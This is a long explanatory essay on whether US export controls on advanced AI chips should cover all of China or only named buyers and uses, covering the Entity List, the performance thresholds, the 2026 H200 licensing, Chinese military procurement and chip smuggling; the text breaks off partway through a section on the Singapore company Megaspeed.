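# Should AI chip export controls cover whole countries or target specific end users?

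## How US export rules decide who may buy an AI chip

Companies use advanced AI chips to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China, under rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether BIS should restrict sales to every buyer in a country or only sales to specific buyers and for specific uses that it considers dangerous.

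The chip itself does little to settle who may buy it. A retailer can use Nvidia's H100 to predict what a shopper will buy next, and an army can use the same chip to train a model for electronic warfare. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that first restricted the chips, BIS officials listed the uses that worried them: faster military planning, autonomous weapons systems, the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and mass surveillance. In November 2026, BIS wrote a new control on data centres but exempted the recommender systems of retailers and social media companies. BIS wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

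### Four tests

US rules classify sales by where the chip is going, who is buying it, where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, and what the buyer will do with it.

The destination test is the least selective. A country-wide control requires a licence to send a product to any buyer in a given country, whether military or civilian, and the exporter needs little more than a delivery address to tell whether it applies.

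An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. The main one is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that BIS first published in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might pass goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to anything contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Entity List*. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, as BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains. The committee needs specific facts that give reasonable cause for suspicion, not a conviction. The regulation, as BIS publishes it, gives each entry its own licence requirement and its own policy for reviewing applications, and an entry can be a suspicious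 address with no name attached.

A list restricts only the buyers it names, and a listed company's unlisted subsidiary is legally a different buyer. The Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027. A listing can also harm an unrelated company that shares the listed name. BIS listed SATCO GmbH of Bremen after tying the name to an illegal procurement ring, although no company of that name legally existed there. It deleted the entry in 2015 after an unrelated SATCO GmbH complained that the listing was harming it.

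Under the headquarters rule, an advanced chip needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Iran and Russia. The rule dates from 17 November 2023 and applies wherever the buyer itself is located. After BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme of three tiers of access to chips, exporters asked whether BIS still enforced the headquarters rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that it does.

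Finally, an end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. The October 2022 rule requires a licence for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, whoever owns the machine. A seller cannot tell from an invoice how an item will be used, so these controls usually apply only when the seller knows, or has good reason to know, what the buyer intends.

US rules also cover chips that never enter the United States. Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips with American equipment and software, and BIS uses its "foreign direct product" rules to claim authority over foreign goods that depend on US technology in this way.

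### What a licence requirement does

A licence requirement obliges the seller to apply to BIS before shipping. Officials can then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, so the requirement is not in itself a ban. Their likely decision depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the sale unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they assess each sale with no presumption either way. BIS also uses a presumption of approval for some countries that it wants to monitor but not cut off.

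What newspapers call a chip ban is usually a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes this point about memory chips.

The choice of license review policy affects whether companies apply at all, because firms that expect a refusal mostly don't. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips for buyers in China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS predicted that the change would bring about 100 more applications a year.

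### Four buyers

Suppose four customers order the same advanced chips in December 2026, and none of them is on the Entity List. The table shows which tests would require the seller to get a licence.

| Buyer | Destination | Entity List | Headquarters | End use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military laboratory in Beijing | Yes | Only if named | Yes | Yes, if the seller knows of a supercomputer or a banned weapons use |
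| Online retailer in Hangzhou | Yes | Only if named | Yes | No, unless the chips go into a supercomputer |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company | Since November 2026 | Only if named | Yes | Since November 2026, for a large data centre |
| Singapore-owned data centre in Malaysia, renting to a Chinese AI company | Since November 2026 | Only if named | No | Since November 2026, above a size limit and if the seller knows |

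Everyone wants to stop the laboratory from buying chips. The destination test blocks the sale even if the seller doesn't know that the customer is military. The Entity List would block it only after American officials had identified the laboratory and voted to list it.

The retailer needs a licence only because it is based in China, whereas a system that restricted only named buyers and particular uses would let it buy freely. The exemption for recommender systems does not help with this order, because it covers computing power the retailer rents from a data centre abroad, not chips it buys.

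The Malaysian subsidiary is restricted mainly by the headquarters rule. CSIS gives the similar example of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which cannot legally avoid the limits on advanced memory chips by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. Before November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could generally buy AI processors without a licence if it was not on the Entity List or in a restricted destination.

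The rented data centre is the hardest of the four. Its owner is Singaporean, the chips stay in Malaysia, and the Chinese customer never takes possession of them. Until November 2026 such a sale ordinarily needed no licence. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

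Under the end-use test, sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12,000,000 units of the official performance measure, or about 760 H100s. The destination test also applies to a data centre in Malaysia, because BIS added a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries at the same time. It would apply even if all the data centre's customers were Malaysian hospitals. In a country with no such requirement, only the end-use test would apply.

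### From listing buyers to covering a country

BIS began by restricting named organisations. In February 2015 it listed China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which US officials believed were used for work on nuclear explosives. The listing required licences for every product under BIS's authority, but BIS would review applications case by case rather than presume denial. It gave no advance notice, saying that a warning would let the targets stock up, invent aliases or change their addresses.

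In June 2019, BIS still had to add four aliases that the university had used since its listing, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The same rule listed the supercomputer maker Sugon and related companies. Sugon had publicly acknowledged a variety of military customers, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). In April 2021, BIS listed four more national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three organisations that designed chips (BIS 2021).

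Whereas the supercomputer listings had covered nearly all products for a few buyers, the October 2022 rule required a licence to send certain products to anyone in China. BIS created one control category for chips above a certain performance and another for computers containing them, and it reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial. It also kept the list and extended the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on it to more foreign-made goods. BIS argued that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry, had made it harder to tell which goods were for a forbidden use.

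Replying to critics a year later, BIS (2023) called its rules "focused" and contrasted them with broad controls, such as those on an entire country. The rules were focused in that they covered only certain products, but they applied to every Chinese company that wanted one of the restricted chips.

In October 2023 BIS kept the China-wide requirement and added the headquarters rule. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries. Applications for countries outside the arms-embargoed group had a presumption of approval unless the buyer had a parent company in that group. BIS also continued to add individual companies to the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records that 13 Chinese chip developers were added that month.

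### How the performance thresholds work

The 2022 rule covered every buyer but only some chips. To be covered, a chip generally had to reach thresholds for both processing speed and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. The exchange rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked processors.

Requiring both numbers left an obvious way out. Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for China, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links and much the same processing speed for AI work. They fell below the limit on links, so Nvidia could sell them without a licence. In 2023 BIS removed link speed from the definition, and the A800 and H800 came under control. (One reply to a commenter in the 2023 rule states that BIS kept the link-speed measure. The definition that took effect does not contain it.)

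BIS also replaced its measure of speed. Exporters had complained that the old one relied on counting "operations", a word the rule did not define and the industry did not use consistently, and BIS agreed that it was ambiguous. The new measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and BIS uses whichever number length gives the highest result. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same. A manufacturer therefore can't bring a chip under the limit by quoting its speed at a different number length.

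The stricter of the two chip categories starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. BIS also includes chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their TPP divided by their area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. Without this second measure, a buyer could have built a powerful machine from a larger number of small, efficient chips, each below 4,800.

### The mixture in force

All four tests apply as of December 2026, and BIS weighs them differently for different products. Memory chips are the clearest example. According to CSIS, the December 2024 rules put the most advanced kind under a country-wide control, but an older kind may still go to China if the manufacturer sells it directly to the final user and that user does not use it for AI. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries is written as a destination test, but it does not apply to companies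 headquartered in the United States that meet its reporting conditions.

Most of the practical choices, then, are about whether to rely more on lists or on country-wide rules to control the most capable processors. If BIS relied mainly on the Entity List and end-use controls, the Hangzhou retailer could buy its chips right away, but American officials would have to identify the Beijing laboratory, under whatever name it was using, before it bought chips too.

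## The arguments for naming buyers and for covering all of China

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that the Chinese military should not get advanced American chips. People who want BIS to restrict only named buyers don't think that aim justifies losing the rest of the Chinese market. Supporters of countrywide controls doubt that BIS can let a retailer in Hangzhou buy chips without chips also reaching a military laboratory in Beijing, and some would refuse the retailer even if BIS could prevent that.

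### Selling to everyone who is not on a list

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published plans for end-user controls before BIS restricted AI chips across China. Saif Khan set out a detailed one in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). The United States and its allies would first stop selling China the equipment that makes advanced chips, so that Chinese companies had to keep importing chips. They would then refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military, and sell to everyone else for peaceful uses. The equipment had to come first because, according to an early CSET paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a country that loses access to chips but can still buy the machines will probably invest in making its own.

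Khan's main reason for keeping civilian sales open was that losing private Chinese buyers could, Khan wrote, "severely and irreparably harm" American chipmakers. Those buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese state subsidies to the domestic industry were about $15 billion a year. The spending figure covers all kinds of chips, so it overstates what a ban on AI processors alone would cost.

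The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, proposed a simpler version in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* in December 2025. Under its plan, American companies could not sell any chip, however ordinary, to organisations on the Entity List or the Defense Department's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. If those lists missed some of the military's suppliers, the Commerce Department would write another list. Other Chinese companies could order a new American chip after a fixed wait of, say, 6 or 12 months.

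ITIF wants to slow the Chinese chip industry down, though it does not expect to keep China dependent on American chips forever. It argues that a new generation of chips costs a great deal to design before the first one is sold, so the company with the most customers can spend the most on the next generation. A sale in China therefore brings in money for American research and takes a customer away from a Chinese rival. ITIF had made the same point in May 2025, after new restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, cost the company $5.5 billion.

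Nvidia also argues that lost sales fund its Chinese rivals, and it stands to gain more than anyone if officials agree. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, lobbied for months before the Trump administration eased its policy on the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company also worries about software. Developers program its chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a customer who switches to another make of chip has to replace much of that work. If Chinese developers can't get Nvidia chips, they have a reason to build an alternative to CUDA, which could later win customers outside China too.

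### Refusing every Chinese buyer

Gregory Allen of CSIS addressed this objection in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rule. Nvidia then had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, by one brokerage's estimate, and Chinese designers could not catch up because they had too few customers. Allen agreed that a ban on chip sales alone would have given them the customers they needed. But BIS had also restricted design software, manufacturing equipment and the components for building that equipment, so Chinese designers could find plenty of buyers and still struggle to get advanced chips made.

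Khan had wanted to block the equipment too, but Allen's analysis differs on the chips because of military-civil fusion. If Chinese policy is to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces, a sale to a private company may also help the military. Allen described the earlier attempt to separate the two as a failure. After the 2015 restrictions on the National University of Defense Technology, Intel stopped selling to it directly, but shell companies kept buying the banned processors and the university built new supercomputers with them. In Allen's account, Biden officials concluded that the only realistic way to end military use was "to end all sales to China".

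That argument would be much weaker if officials became better at identifying military buyers. Another argument doesn't depend on identifying them, because it concerns the total number of chips in China, whoever owns them. A country with more chips can train more models, run more experiments and serve more customers, and the revenue pays for further research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for research, not for training or running the models it sold. On this view, the important question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

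*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, compares how much new AI computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. The United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China with no exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unlimited H200 sales. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how many chips China would buy, or how much American developers will use the fast, low-precision arithmetic that only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support. The institute argues that keeping Blackwells out of China would not be enough, because a Chinese company could link more of the older chips together to match an American training cluster, which it estimates would cost about 50% more.

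Khan co-wrote the report, which clearly departs from the 2021 plan. By late 2025 the United States had restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment, and Chinese factories could not make advanced chips in quantity. Khan had once recommended selling chips for peaceful uses under roughly these conditions, but the 2025 report treats large sales as a loss to the United States even if every buyer is a civilian.

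Tight limits on chip sales to China have support from both parties in Congress. John Moolenaar, as chair of the House Select Committee on China, objected when the administration reopened H20 sales in July 2025. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill on chip exports, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries. Congress could then block a licence by joint resolution, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026). The bill would take some of the decision away from a president whom its supporters did not trust to refuse sales, but it would not itself ban them.

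Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had already objected to H200 sales in a letter to the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, they cited the Justice Department's description of the chips as "integral to modern military applications". If that description of the chips is right, a buyer's clean record offers limited comfort, but it is not evidence that any particular internet company passes its chips to the army.

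### Small yard, high fence

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used the phrase "small yard, high fence" for putting very tight controls on very few technologies. Both camps say they follow this policy, because they measure the yard differently. Biden officials counted the products controlled, so they thought a rule could shut out every Chinese buyer and still leave the yard small. ITIF wants to revive the strategy but also cares how much harmless trade it stops, and complains that the Biden administration kept adding chips to the controls and new measures against evasion.

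Part of that growth happened without anyone deciding on it, because ordinary processors get faster every year and more of them exceed a fixed performance limit. CSET researchers checked manufacturers' data sheets in 2024 and found that Tesla's D1 chip might already need a full licence for China, while 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to fall under a lighter requirement. According to Export Compliance Daily's (2024) summary of their findings, exempting general-purpose processors would give China more chips for running AI, but controlling them across the whole country could send revenue to Chinese designers.

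### The January 2026 attempt to screen Chinese buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's switch to case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips fell between the two positions, since every sale to China still needed a licence. Chips qualified for this review if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but faster memory, is within both limits.

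The exporter also has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider a sale in this way:

- The buyer must not be on the Entity List or be a military or weapons user, and must not let any such organisation use the chips remotely.
- The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its own cloud customers, and must name any customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment and confirm the chips' performance.
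- Shipments of the product to China, measured in processing power, must stay at or below half of all the shipments to American customers since its launch.
- The exports must not delay any American customer's order.

The laboratory checks only the chip, and the checks on the customer rely largely on what the customer tells the exporter. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls verification "nearly impossible" once the chips are in China. The policy also treats the same company differently depending on where it builds. A Chinese firm's order for a data centre in China gets an individual review, while an order from its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

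Critics thought the volume cap far too high. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calculated that the cap would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. CNAS (2026) also judged the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests dropping the H200 as the benchmark and allowing only chips that match the best widely available Chinese ones. American companies could then compete for Chinese customers without selling them chips much better than those they could buy at home.

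Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and by May BIS had approved 879,868, close to the number the critics had calculated. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), BIS approved 150,000 each for Tencent and ByteDance, counting their subsidiaries. It approved 75,000 each for Alibaba, DiDi and Kuaishou, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

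Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, although some of the approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. The January conditions refer to the Entity List and BIS's own definitions of military users, not to the Pentagon's list, which ITIF's plan does use. With the 2026 version of the list, that plan would have ruled out 272,000 of the approved chips, or about 31%. A system of named buyers can therefore be stricter than a country-wide licence requirement, if the lists are long and licensing officers approve applications readily. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pushed staff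 to speed up the approvals.

Far fewer chips reached the mainland. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. In November it announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them.

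AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion in those accounts covered all of these chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the H200's usual price. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or the estimate is too high.

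### What the controls did to China's own chip industry

If country-wide limits speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, the United States may lose its market and gain only a few years. The Chinese government already wanted substitutes before 2022, and it was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies when Khan wrote. China's share of world chip production capacity rose from almost nothing in 2000 to 20% in 2020, although foreign companies owned more than 40% of the capacity in China.

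An end-user control on a single company can also lead that company to find other suppliers. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the leading American chip companies' revenues fell by a median of 4 to 9%, Khan found, and Huawei began to replace them with suppliers outside the United States. Any control that cuts off a large customer gives it a reason to look elsewhere, and ITIF's plan would cut off Tencent and Alibaba.

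The country-wide rule gave Chinese chip designers more customers. They had been losing to Nvidia at home, and from 2022 the best Nvidia chips could no longer be legally sold there. By late 2025 the extra demand had not led to many more chips, because factory capacity limited production. The Institute for Progress estimated Chinese output of AI chips at 1 to 4% of American output in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. Chinese production was growing fast (one forecast was that the number of Huawei AI processors would nearly triple during 2026), but American production was growing faster. Huawei did not plan to match Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. These estimates come from opponents of chip sales and were made before most of 2026 had passed, though CNAS's figure for Chinese output also implies a serious shortage.

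Chinese developers found other ways to save computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and competitive models to better memory management and synthetic data, not to the most advanced chips. It accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. So the controls restricted computing power as intended, but a company short of chips could make up for some of the loss with software.

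ITIF's case depends on what happens when sales resume, and 2026 offered a test. If American chips keep Chinese designers from building up a home market, Chinese officials have a reason to keep those chips out. In 2025, they banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned in February that Chinese officials could approve imports selectively or make buyers take domestic chips as well. Beijing then held back the H200 too, even though China made nothing as good and Chinese companies wanted far more than they got. The Institute for Progress had not foreseen this either. In December 2025, it noted that Beijing had not restricted the H200, and it expected Chinese companies to buy the chip in large numbers.

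Chinese officials might not have shut Nvidia out if the United States had never imposed controls. By 2026 Chinese companies had been under American restrictions for more than three years, and the Trump administration had banned the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. This gave Beijing good reason to distrust American suppliers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate inside China in which one camp wanted to buy the best foreign chips for fear of falling further behind. American controls probably weakened that camp. Beijing chose subsidies and the goal of self-sufficiency itself, but the controls made that goal more urgent and protected Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. American approval of the H200 was not enough to undo either effect.

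Limiting controls to named buyers would not necessarily avoid retaliation. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. A day earlier, BIS had restricted exports of advanced memory chips to all of China and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, so China could have been responding to either measure. The trigger was clearer in 2025. Ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September, which extends the reach of a list of named buyers, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. The two governments suspended both measures in November.

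## Whether the buyers that matter can be identified and kept from getting chips

A list of named buyers keeps chips from the Chinese military only if officials know who buys for it and those buyers can't return under other names. The best public evidence of who the buyers are comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which publishes some of its tenders and contract awards. Several groups of American researchers have read them.

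### Who buys for the Chinese military

CSET's 2022 report *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. The military bought the chips through Chinese intermediaries. CSET identified seven of these intermediaries, none of which was on a US end-user list, and probably none of the chips needed a licence at the time. CSET judged end-user controls "likely insufficient" but advised against an embargo, which it expected to alienate Asian partners and damage American chipmakers. It preferred controls based on a chip's technical features, and BIS took that approach in October 2022 when it restricted AI chips across China.

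A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined a much larger set of 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 winners, it looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. These included 243 companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. The vast majority of these companies, and most of the universities among the repeat winners, were under no US sanctions.

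The money was more concentrated, with state-owned companies taking about 63% of the contract value that the PLA published for repeat winners. A list of the big defence groups and their research institutes would therefore cover much of the spending but miss most of the suppliers. Some of those suppliers are hard to identify in advance. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank rated "low risk" in its tracker of Chinese universities, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. But the awards cover drones, software and many other things besides chips, so an unlisted supplier in this study may not be buying American processors.

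Tenders for the chips themselves are more direct evidence. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to research electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100s or A100s.

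WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. In over 540 of them, the buyer named a chip model. The A100, which BIS barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177, and the H100 in 58. WireScreen also found 374 suppliers, from large publicly listed distributors to one-employee companies whose only business was bidding for a single buyer on the Entity List. One contract, worth about $55 million, came from the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the list since 2015.

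WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, claims more in its headline than tenders can prove. The Wire China points out that the records don't show whether restricted items ever reached the military. McFaul and Bresnick also say they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the tenders they read required Chinese technology. There is good evidence that military units keep asking for these chips and that unlisted companies keep offering to supply them, but much weaker evidence that the chips are delivered.

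The orders are also small, which makes them hard to catch. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in roughly the six months to January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million in total, and the sellers had bundled them into contracts worth many millions.

The Chinese military also doesn't always need to buy chips itself. McFaul and Bresnick describe PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, including a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. If it had bought them all legally for civilian use, an end-user rule would have worked as written and the PLA would still have had the models.

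### Huawei, TSMC and Sophgo

Huawei is the clearest example of a buyer that officials had identified but still failed to cut off. It designed its own processors, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured them. Huawei's May 2019 listing at first left much of this manufacturing legal because TSMC made the chips outside the United States. In 2020 BIS extended its authority to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

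TSMC kept making chips for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that was not on the list. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC inside. The chip matched one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies.

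This case is evidence against both lists and country-wide controls, although supporters of country-wide controls cite it against lists. From October 2022, TSMC needed a licence to make a sufficiently powerful AI chip for any customer in China, known to BIS or not. That rule failed too, partly because a chipmaker doesn't always know what a customer's design will do once it is packaged into a finished processor. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling chipmakers to presume that advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless an approved designer or packaging company confirms that they aren't. The new rule covers a type of product and treats unknown customers as suspect, so it is closer to a country-wide control than to a list.

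### New names and the Affiliates Rule

Critics of lists call pursuing one intermediary after another "whack-a-mole", a phrase *Silicon Twist* used in 2022. Listings since then provide more examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. In March 2025, BIS listed two more Chinese companies for selling to companies already listed, including Huawei.

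The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was meant to deal with subsidiaries all at once. Its 50% threshold counts stakes that listed companies hold directly or indirectly, alone or together. Suppose two listed companies own 30% and 25% of an unlisted chip distributor, which in turn owns half of a data-centre business:

- The distributor is restricted, because 30% + 25% = 55%, even though neither owner has a majority.
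- The data-centre business is restricted too, because a restricted company owns half of it. The two listed companies' combined interest in it is only 55% × 50% = 27.5%, but that doesn't matter.
- If one of the listed companies sold six points of its stake in the distributor, the total would fall to 49%, and the rule would no longer automatically cover either business.

The Affiliates Rule would save BIS from finding and voting on every subsidiary, but exporters would have to trace their customers' owners, and McFaul and colleagues call Chinese corporate structures "notoriously opaque". Owners can also rearrange their holdings. BIS listed iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, in 2019. Two years later, iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital then won 20 AI-related military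 contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other company in the CSET study that reported no state ownership. The rule counts shares that listed parties hold, so it would not automatically reach a company owned by a listed company's managers, and it would not reach a front company with no ownership link.

Nobody has seen how well the rule extending end-user controls to affiliates works, because the trade truce with China put it on hold six weeks after BIS published it. According to the suspension notice in the Federal Register, the pause would spare companies an estimated 245 licence applications in a year. The pause was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it by two months without giving a reason.

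### How much gets past the country-wide rules

Covering all of China spares officials from identifying the buyer, but smugglers can still buy chips elsewhere and ship them in. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist reached it by combining public evidence with a probabilistic model, which calculates a range of totals from plausible values for each unknown quantity. The range is wide because so little is known about those quantities. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that we should expect heavy smuggling, given China's long history of evading US controls and how much better Nvidia's chips are than the legal alternatives.

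Epoch AI, a research group with a newer estimate, names two large uncertainties. Nobody can count undetected smuggling, and some of the chips that officials or journalists report as missing may never have reached China. Even the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is less than a sixth of the number BIS licensed for China in the first months of 2026.

Criminal cases give a firmer minimum. The Justice Department announced several between late 2025 and early 2026:

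- In November 2025, it charged four people in Florida over a scheme that sent about 400 A100s to China. They had received nearly $4 million from China, according to prosecutors.
- In December 2025, it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export.
- In March 2026, it charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers through the scheme, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

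The Super Micro case is many times larger than the other two combined, although it is only alleged. If prosecutors are right, that one scheme moved more hardware than all 50 diverted shipments C4ADS found in trade records from 2023 to 2025, which were together worth about $13.4 million.

How much these leaks matter depends on the purpose of the controls. A smuggler who delivers 16 H100s to a PLA laboratory has filled the lab's whole order but barely changed the number of chips in China. A rule meant only to keep chips from the military can therefore fail even if it stops nearly every chip, while a rule meant to limit China's total computing power can still limit it substantially if tens of thousands leak through. Leaks as large as CNAS's upper estimates would be a serious problem for either rule.

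Smuggling is a weak argument for lists, because if BIS restricted only named buyers, an unlisted Chinese reseller could openly import H100s and sell them to a listed laboratory. The China-wide rule at least makes that harder. WireScreen found failed tenders, shortages of suppliers and higher costs after the controls began, though military buyers kept trying to buy chips.

### Megaspeed and the decision to list

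Officials can also identify a suspicious buyer and fail to list it. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. US investigators suspected it of sending some of the chips to China, which Megaspeed denies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China*). C4ADS found a complicated set of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, which is far from proof.

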